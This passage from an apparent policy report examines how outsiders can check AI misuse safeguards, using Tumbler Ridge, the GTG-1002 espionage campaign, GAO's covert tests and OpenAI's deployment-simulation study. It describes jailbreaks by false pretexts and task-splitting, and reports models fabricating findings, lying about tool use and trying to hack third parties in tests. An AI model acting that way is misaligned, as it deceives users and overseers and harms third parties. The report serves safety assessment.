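Social media companies disclose somewhat more. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for its content moderation and said that it had cut its median response time to Trusted Flaggers, organisations that report illegal content under EU rules, by 20 hours. Outsiders can track the accuracy rate from one report to the next, although it does not measure how much harmful content the systems missed.

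The EU rules also require AI companies to report median times to action, which come closer to measuring adherence than raw counts do. According to OpenAI's cover letter, a median of "0 hours" means that action took up to half an hour, and the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 200 hours, the category would show 2 hours even if nine in ten reports were in the slowest one. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so a rise in suspensions might mean that more users got a warning and kept their accounts.

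In a small outside test in September 2025, researchers used the account of a fictitious 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a single reply in two weeks, which came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering. Staff may have read the other 19 without replying. Under its present policy, OpenAI promises to tell people about any enforcement only "as appropriate", so not replying might not breach the policy.

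Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse probably didn't. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or signed up from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, whereas the 2025 edition mentioned only breaches of the usage policy. More users or better detection would also raise the total. By comparison, Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned over the year to March 2026.

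Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The reversed bans were 0.4% of all bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher, because most banned users never appealed, and some of them must have had a good case. It is unlikely to be as high as one in nine, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

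The share of banned users who return under another account would be more useful for predicting harm, because those users can still misuse the system. Neither company reports this share on its transparency page, and it is hard to measure because a company can count only the returns it detects.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. The broadcaster DW and others reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

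OpenAI's fullest statement is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but made no referral because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral.

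The exact rule is unclear. Gizmodo described the published process as one in which reviewers can report a person who represents an imminent threat to others, which suggests that the rule permitted a referral without requiring it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company, quotes the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as "credible or imminent". The difference matters because a detailed plan with no date could meet the standard with "or" but not with "and". O'Leary's letter uses "and", so that was probably the working rule.

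According to OpenAI, the reviewers followed the rule. Edelson relays press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This disagreement doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, because reviewers can easily disagree in good faith about what counts as imminent. Carroll and colleagues had already identified vagueness as lowering adherence in health programmes.

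For now, only OpenAI's word supports the claim that staff applied the rule correctly, because outsiders can't check it without the shooter's conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

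OpenAI's changes to the rule are the best evidence that the rule itself was at fault. O'Leary explains that the company made its criteria more flexible in the months before the letter, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. If that is right, the two versions of the rule lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence, and following the old version more faithfully would not have brought in the police. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting the next February.

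Missing the shooter's second account was a different kind of failure, because the design was sensible but the safeguard didn't achieve its purpose. OpenAI had a system meant to recognise people who return after a ban for violent activity, but it didn't detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. Whether that counts as poor adherence depends on whether OpenAI had set a target for how many returning users the system should catch. In the letter, OpenAI mentions no such target but promises to strengthen its detection of repeat offenders and periodically check its thresholds for flagging violence.

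ChatGPT's refusals may also have failed. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, a journalist who obtained some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, monitoring had to make up for a refusal that should have come earlier.

OpenAI has since changed more of the design. On 30 October 2026 it announced limits on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs. It also reported over 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users in the quarter. OpenAI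 gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many cases met the threshold, how quickly OpenAI passed them on, or how many the police thought worth pursuing. OpenAI may give a fuller account in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027 and update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

A looser threshold can also harm people, though less visibly. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups more often. She also points out that AI companies lack the training and legal standards for assessing threats that therapists have, who must warn potential victims when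 a threat is credible. These objections are persuasive because genuine threats are so rare that any rule loose enough to flag people who never mention a date or a target will also flag many who intend no harm.

### GTG-1002

In the second case, the harm happened while the attackers were still using the system. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

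The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary security software such as network scanners and password crackers. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, to get past the model's refusals. They also split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

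Monitoring eventually detected the group. Anthropic attributes this to the "sustained nature of the attack" and concedes that the deception had kept the group hidden long enough to launch its campaign. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

By then, the group had sent thousands of requests at its peak, with a sustained rate of several operations per second. In at least some intrusions it had completed every stage from scanning to data theft, which a ban can't undo, and there are signs that it also passed its access to other teams, which a ban can't undo either. Anthropic gives no start date for the activity, so the time from first misuse to first ban, the most useful measure of adherence here, is unknown.

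In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, write an exploit and enter the network, with two to ten minutes of human work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Monitoring that reviewed each day's logs the next morning could run exactly on schedule and still be too late to stop such a theft. Claude sometimes slowed the attackers by inventing findings or reporting passwords that didn't work, but that was a flaw in the model, not a safeguard.

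Anthropic's response suggests a gap in the design more than a failure to follow it. The company expanded detection to cover "novel threat patterns", improved its cyber classifiers and began to prototype early detection of autonomous attacks. If its existing rules had covered this pattern and staff had neglected to apply them, it would have had different things to fix. But the report doesn't identify a rule that should have raised an alarm sooner or give a target for response time, so a failure to follow the design remains possible.

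It is also unclear how well the correction worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of that method. These findings don't prove that the new detection failed, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and better detection would also uncover more of them.

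In one of those cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use an AI model. They used it for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and continue attacking an earlier victim. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, so neither identity checks at sign-up nor bans on past offenders will stop them. Another breach by the same network took hours from first access to bulk theft of data. A response within a day would have been too late for that victim, but it might have spared several others over the three weeks.

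## How do outsiders check that a safeguard is in place and working?

Most of the evidence on OpenAI's referral decision and on Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders who want to check such accounts can use three criteria from older computer security work by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked whether agencies could be reasonably sure that they had implemented their controls correctly, that the controls operated as intended, and that they produced the desired outcome. The first two criteria concern adherence. For an AI safeguard, the desired outcome is less misuse.

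GAO also found that some agencies had not tested their controls as prescribed, or had test plans that omitted weaknesses already reported to them. Checks, like safeguards, may therefore not be carried out as designed.

### What each method can establish

The easiest method is to compare a company's safety framework, usage policies and technical reports with one another and with any applicable standard. This can reveal that a safeguard's design is too vague to test, as with OpenAI's moderation policy, which sets no error rate for its flags. Internal records such as configuration files and change logs could help a reviewer discover problems these documents don't show, such as engineers forgetting to connect a classifier to a new product, but the company usually decides who sees those records. Even a government can have difficulty getting them, as British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI over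 the Tumbler Ridge conversations shows.

Outsiders can check more when the company cooperates. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker, but it later combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent had access to in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. This isn't misuse in the sense used here, because the victim would have been the user. But it shows why early access and time matter, since a tester who knew less about the system might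 well have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

The system that outsiders test may differ from the one the public uses. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI and Anthropic models internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers for a series of tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. OpenAI replied that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That objection is correct about the safeguards, because a test with the classifiers off can't measure how well they work, although it can show what behavior they have to stop.

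When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, both used developer APIs, and each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can include extra instructions and filters.

Covert testing avoids this problem because the tester uses the same product as everyone else, and the company has no chance to prepare. GAO has used the method for years. *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes one operation in which investigators with counterfeit documents posed as employees of a licensed company and carried radioactive material across both the northern and southern US borders. Someone reviewing the written licensing rules would probably not have predicted that. But a covert tester of a chatbot sees only the final answer. If harmful text appears, the tester doesn't know whether the classifier missed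 it, was switched off for that account, or never covered the topic.

An assessor who works inside the company, with ongoing access to its settings and logs, could check what share of traffic a classifier scores, whether its threshold changed after a launch, and how long flagged items wait for review. Companies' public reports mostly omit these measures of adherence. This arrangement limits the assessor's independence, because the assessor depends on the company for access and perhaps for pay, and may need its permission to publish.

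| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | What the design requires, and whether anyone could test it | Whether the safeguard is running |
| Testing with company access | How each layer performs on the version under test | Whether the public gets the same configuration |
| Covert testing | Whether a person with an ordinary account can get past all the layers | Which layer failed, and how often other people would succeed |
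| Embedded assessment | Coverage, changes to settings and the handling of flags over time | Whether the assessor can report bad news |

None of these methods measures misuse by real users. Embedded assessors come closest, since they could read the company's records of it, but those records leave out any misuse the monitoring missed.

### The AISI Principles

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* sets out five steps for developers and for the outsiders who assess them. A developer that wanted to keep its model from helping novices write ransomware would apply these steps as follows.

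The developer first states which harm the safeguards should prevent, who it expects to attempt that harm, and what skill and resources it assumes those people have. These requirements need to be specific enough that a tester could show them to be false, such as "A person without programming experience should not get working ransomware after a week of trying" rather than "Our model is safe against cyber misuse."

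Next, the developer writes a safeguards plan that lists the measures it will use to meet the requirement and explains how they work together. For ransomware, these might be trained refusals, a classifier on the model's output and a weekly review of suspicious accounts. An outsider can then measure adherence by comparing the running system with the plan.

In the third step, the developer collects and documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It might hire red-teamers to play the novice, pay outsiders for jailbreaks, and measure how much traffic the classifier covers. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, and the developer should record them. For example, two days of red-teaming provide little evidence about what someone could do in a week.

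The fourth step is a plan for assessment after release. In it, the developer sets how often it will repeat the tests and which events, such as a new jailbreak spreading online, will trigger an extra round. The plan also needs to cover what the developer will do if the safeguards no longer meet the requirement. Without this, the company could keep a good launch-day result in its documents long after it stopped being true.

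Finally, the developer justifies its conclusion that the evidence and the plan for later assessment are enough. Outside experts should have a chance to criticise this reasoning. The AISI has also worked out how to use the same material in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

The developer does most of the work, and a company that sets a weak requirement in the first step can complete the other four without much difficulty. The advantage is that the weak requirement is then in writing. Suppose a company promised only to make attack planning slower and more annoying. A tester who got a plan after many refusals would confirm that the safeguard met its requirement, and critics could then argue about whether the requirement was good enough.

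### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, at Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO carried out the most prominent covert test of AI safeguards so far. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, reports the results.

GAO chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. After talking to experts, GAO settled on two scenarios. In one, an attacker wants to cause mass casualties with an improvised explosive device. In the other, an attacker wants to cause economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them only by letters, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answer.

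All four platforms applied some safeguard, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. Both platforms in the first scenario proposed a vehicle bomb and named a building, a date and a time. In the second, one platform proposed a drone and the other firearms. Both named specific substations, but one gave no timing and the other gave only a season.

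GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was good enough to use. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the devices would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). The investigators did not test every instruction, and they changed some checks for safety reasons.

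The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the bomb plans contained no hallucinations (invented facts). That seems a little too strong, because only the bomb plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that an actual attack would have succeeded.

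The investigators put the attack plans together from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). A person with less experience might have asked worse questions or missed an error.

### What the companies disputed

Anthropic raised the most important objection when it pointed out that GAO had no baseline without an AI model and so did not measure uplift, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. A web search might have done nearly as well. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, which had a web-search baseline, about a third of the responses went beyond that baseline. The platforms GAO tested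 plausibly gave some uplift too, but the pilot can't confirm this because it used different prompts and mostly open-weight models.

GAO accepted Anthropic's other criticisms of the method, which were that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and didn't support comparisons between platforms. One success in one trial is consistent with almost any success rate above a few per cent, so a platform whose safeguards investigators would get past 10% of the time could have produced the same row in GAO's table as one where they would succeed 90% of the time. The tests did show that skilled, persistent users could get such information from all four products that spring. According to the Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can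 do this, although it said it could not verify GAO's findings.

OpenAI argued that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology section and answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That answer is enough to judge whether the safeguard held, but a reader would need the breakdown OpenAI asked for to estimate how much the chatbot helped.

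The companies also said the results were out of date. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology, including its safety training and a model configuration meant to refuse requests even when their criminal intent is hidden. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making a similar point about the GPT-6 models.

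To support its claim, OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind those three. GAO did not verify OpenAI's check.

A replay also overstates how well the newer model resists misuse, because the requests are fixed in advance. In the original test, the investigators wrote each request after seeing how the older model had answered the previous one. If Astra had refused a request, they would have tried something else, as they did in the spring. The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI closed the particular gaps GAO found, but somebody would have to run the test again to learn whether Astra would resist the same people for 12 hours.

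Older GAO operations ended with a "corrective action briefing", in which investigators shared their results with the organization they had tested and, if necessary, suggested remedies. This time GAO interviewed officials from all four companies but withheld its prompts from the published report. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic wrote that it would welcome more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO has good reason to keep the prompts from the public but much less reason to keep them from the companies, because a covert test is much less useful if the company can't find the fault afterwards.

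### How the safeguards could work and the test still succeed

In a video interview produced by GAO, Walsh described GAO's discussions with one company about more than 300 of the prompts, FedScoop reports. The company's representatives said that a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third steered the investigators towards something less dangerous. By the company's count, the safeguards worked almost every time. Walsh replied that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work", because the investigators had got what they were after.

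Both descriptions can be right because a small failure rate adds up over many attempts. If a model handles 99% of dangerous requests as designed, and failures are independent, someone who makes 325 attempts has a 96% chance of at least one failure and should expect about three. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the model could fail on no more than about one request in 6,300. Real failures are not independent, because a user learns from each refusal, so the attacker's chances are probably better than this calculation suggests. A high refusal rate on single prompts therefore doesn't show that a model will withstand someone who keeps trying for a few hours.

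If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT violated the policy in three of 325 responses, or about 0.9%, yet GAO still ended with a usable plan. Those three responses may have contained the critical details, or the investigators may have built much of the plan from answers that the policy allows. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to refuse when the available context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. Under that rule, a model adheres to its design when it answers a question about a city's public events. Better adherence would fix the three bad responses, but people could still misuse the permitted answers.

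Lighter checks on GAO's accounts may instead have been part of the design. SpaceXAI replied that it moderates some accounts more strictly than others, and that the paid US accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. This approach spares paying customers needless refusals. Most people who want to do harm may well prefer a free account, but anyone who learns that paid accounts are checked less strictly can buy a subscription.

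Outsiders also need to know which misuse a safeguard is meant to block. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, for example, cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives and the electrical grid, so a classifier with that scope could have worked perfectly without blocking anything. GAO's anonymous results don't show which of the companies' safeguards, if any, were relevant to the scenario each platform received.

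The evidence on enforcement after the fact was mixed. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. That may have been prompt by the company's own standard, but it would still have been too late to keep the plan from the user. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or software errors. An assessor with access to the logs could probably have found out in minutes.

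### Which rules require a check

Some of the main rules for advanced AI developers require a company to publish a framework, some require it to follow the framework, and few require anyone else to confirm that it has.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, though the framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors. The attorney general would otherwise depend on whistleblowers, incident reports and the company's own publications to learn of a breach.

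SB 53 is also narrow in scope. For misuse, its definition of catastrophic risk centres on expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither of GAO's scenarios fits that definition, so a developer could have complied fully with the law and its model could still have produced the plans.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more requirements on adherence. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess, at least once a year, whether they have followed their frameworks, and to record any departures and the reasons for them. The companies still check themselves, but they send the assessment to the EU's AI Office, where a regulator reads it. The code also calls for independent evaluators to help test the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one. Signing is voluntary,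 but the AI Act behind the code is binding and lets the AI Office demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a US federal review of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The review covers national security risks before release, so it would not by itself show whether safeguards stay in place afterwards.

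Embedded assessment could fill part of that gap, but so far companies have only promised it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The value of these pledges will depend on their terms. Evaluators who can inspect live settings and publish without approval could establish more about adherence than any method GAO used. If they see only selected documents, their work would amount to document review.

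### Claims that a company broke its own framework

No regulator or court has publicly found that a leading developer broke its own safety framework. Because there are so few outside checks, the lack of such a finding is weak evidence that no leading developer has broken one.

The closest case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by launching the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. The disputed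 safeguards address the model's own conduct more than misuse, but the same argument would apply to either. When a law binds a company to its own framework, the company can benefit from vague wording that it wrote itself.

In June 2026, officials complained that Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model without waiting for the federal review. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, the clearinghouse that could have approved the release did not exist yet, and the scheme was supposed to be voluntary. The officials also claimed that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, but nobody had confirmed that the jailbreak existed or how serious it was. The government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, but said the concern did not justify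 the order.

Even if every accusation were true, Anthropic would have disregarded the government's wishes without violating its own framework. Such a dispute is hard to settle when nobody has written down the standard. Anyone who works with these models expects some jailbreak to succeed, so a useful standard has to say how severe a breach is acceptable and how quickly the developer must respond. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration on this. Their letter, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the government's standards for judging a model's national security risk opaque.

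## Do pre-release tests predict how a deployed system behaves?

The federal review set up in June 2026, like most red-teaming by AI companies, takes place before a model is released. Its findings apply to the released product only if the model behaves in use much as it did in testing. OpenAI can check this better than outsiders can because it has both its test results and the logs of what ChatGPT did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used those logs to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave, and then counted how often they did. The study grades the models' replies, so its evidence is about how a running system responds to real requests, and it doesn't follow what users did with the replies.

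### Why a test score can mislead

OpenAI's regular pre-release test for prohibited content uses "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. GPT-5.1 failed 8.7% of those about sexual content involving minors. Williams and colleagues found such content in 9.4 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the failure rate in the test was about 900 times the rate in use. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

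The failure rate on a hard test sometimes moves in the opposite direction from the rate in real use, so the test may not show whether a new model will behave better once deployed. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing (requests for help with violent harm or related crimes) rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In ChatGPT, the rate of failing replies in this category fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

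The tested system may also lack some of the public version's safeguards, as in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. OpenAI ran its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant on the base model, "without system-level safeguards", to make sure the model's own behaviour was acceptable. The results probably overstate how much harmful content reaches users.

Conditions keep changing after release. Companies edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and users bring new requests when a tool launches or something happens in the news. In the ChatGPT data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor. Williams and colleagues can't tell how much of this variation came from users and how much from OpenAI's adjustments during the same weeks. A single measurement of a safeguard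 after launch is therefore likely to go out of date, perhaps within a month.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation is meant to remove most of these differences by testing a new model on a random sample of what people recently asked the old one. In an invented example, a tenant asks GPT-5.2 for help with a letter about late rent, gets two drafts, and then asks how to forge the landlord's signature. OpenAI's software removes account identifiers and other identifying information. The researchers keep the conversation through the forgery request, delete GPT-5.2's answer to it, and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 answer instead.

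A grader model then labels the new answer, using a written description of each kind of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind across many conversations is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the observed rates with the forecasts. A separate automated audit searches the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour not listed in advance.

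The simulation stops after one reply and doesn't include the tenant's response to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven concern prohibited content and sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and help with crimes, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about what its tools returned. Only a few of the 20 would usually involve misuse by the user.

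For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models are weaker evidence because they are retrospective, and researchers who already know the outcomes can unintentionally tune a method to match them.

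### How good were the forecasts?

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The team made the Challenging Prompts forecast by fitting a line for each category through the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for such a fit. This baseline exists only for nine categories of prohibited content.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, observed |
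|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

A model with a perfect test score can still fail in deployment. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, yet in real use it gave prohibited help of this kind in roughly one reply in 8,800. The simulation's forecast was very close to that rate. It also matched the rate for violent wrongdoing exactly, but some of that must be luck, because the same method forecast 6.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and the real rate was 24.9.

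The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Someone relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues measure such misses by multiplicative error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, which here is about 21. This measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A ratio suits rare events better than a difference does, since a gap of 33 per 100,000 would be minor for fabricated facts but enormous for extremism.

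Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. But among the 11 categories of prohibited or sensitive content for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts were too low and only two were too high. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would prefer forecasts that are too high.

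### The comparison with existing tests

In the study's best-known result, simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These cases are pooled over three releases and include only changes by a factor of at least 1.5, in categories for which both methods exist.

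Extremism accounts for three of the baseline's six misses. Every model in the comparison passed all of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change each time, and the team counted that as wrong. That scoring is fair, because a test that every model passes gives no warning. Without the extremism cases, though, simulation leads by only two, with 9 of 10 predictions right against 7. For changes smaller than 1.5 times, simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, about what guessing would achieve.

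Simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, averaged over the 20 categories. Simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking lowered its average the most. Its largest gain was on lying about tools, where the rate rose threefold and simulation predicted the increase.

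An earlier version of this comparison looked more favourable to simulation, with a p-value of 0.20. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look bad. It also corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline. Both corrections made the team's own method look worse. Simulation still beat the Challenging Prompts baseline in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

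Across 60 pairs of categories and releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the simulation distinguishes common misbehaviours from rare ones. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate well with them. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

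Williams and colleagues answer that simulation is most valuable when rates change. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and choosing them afterwards selects only cases where the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor. A developer could reasonably use simulation to warn of large shifts, though it missed the tripling of calculator hacking.

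### Errors from the simulation itself

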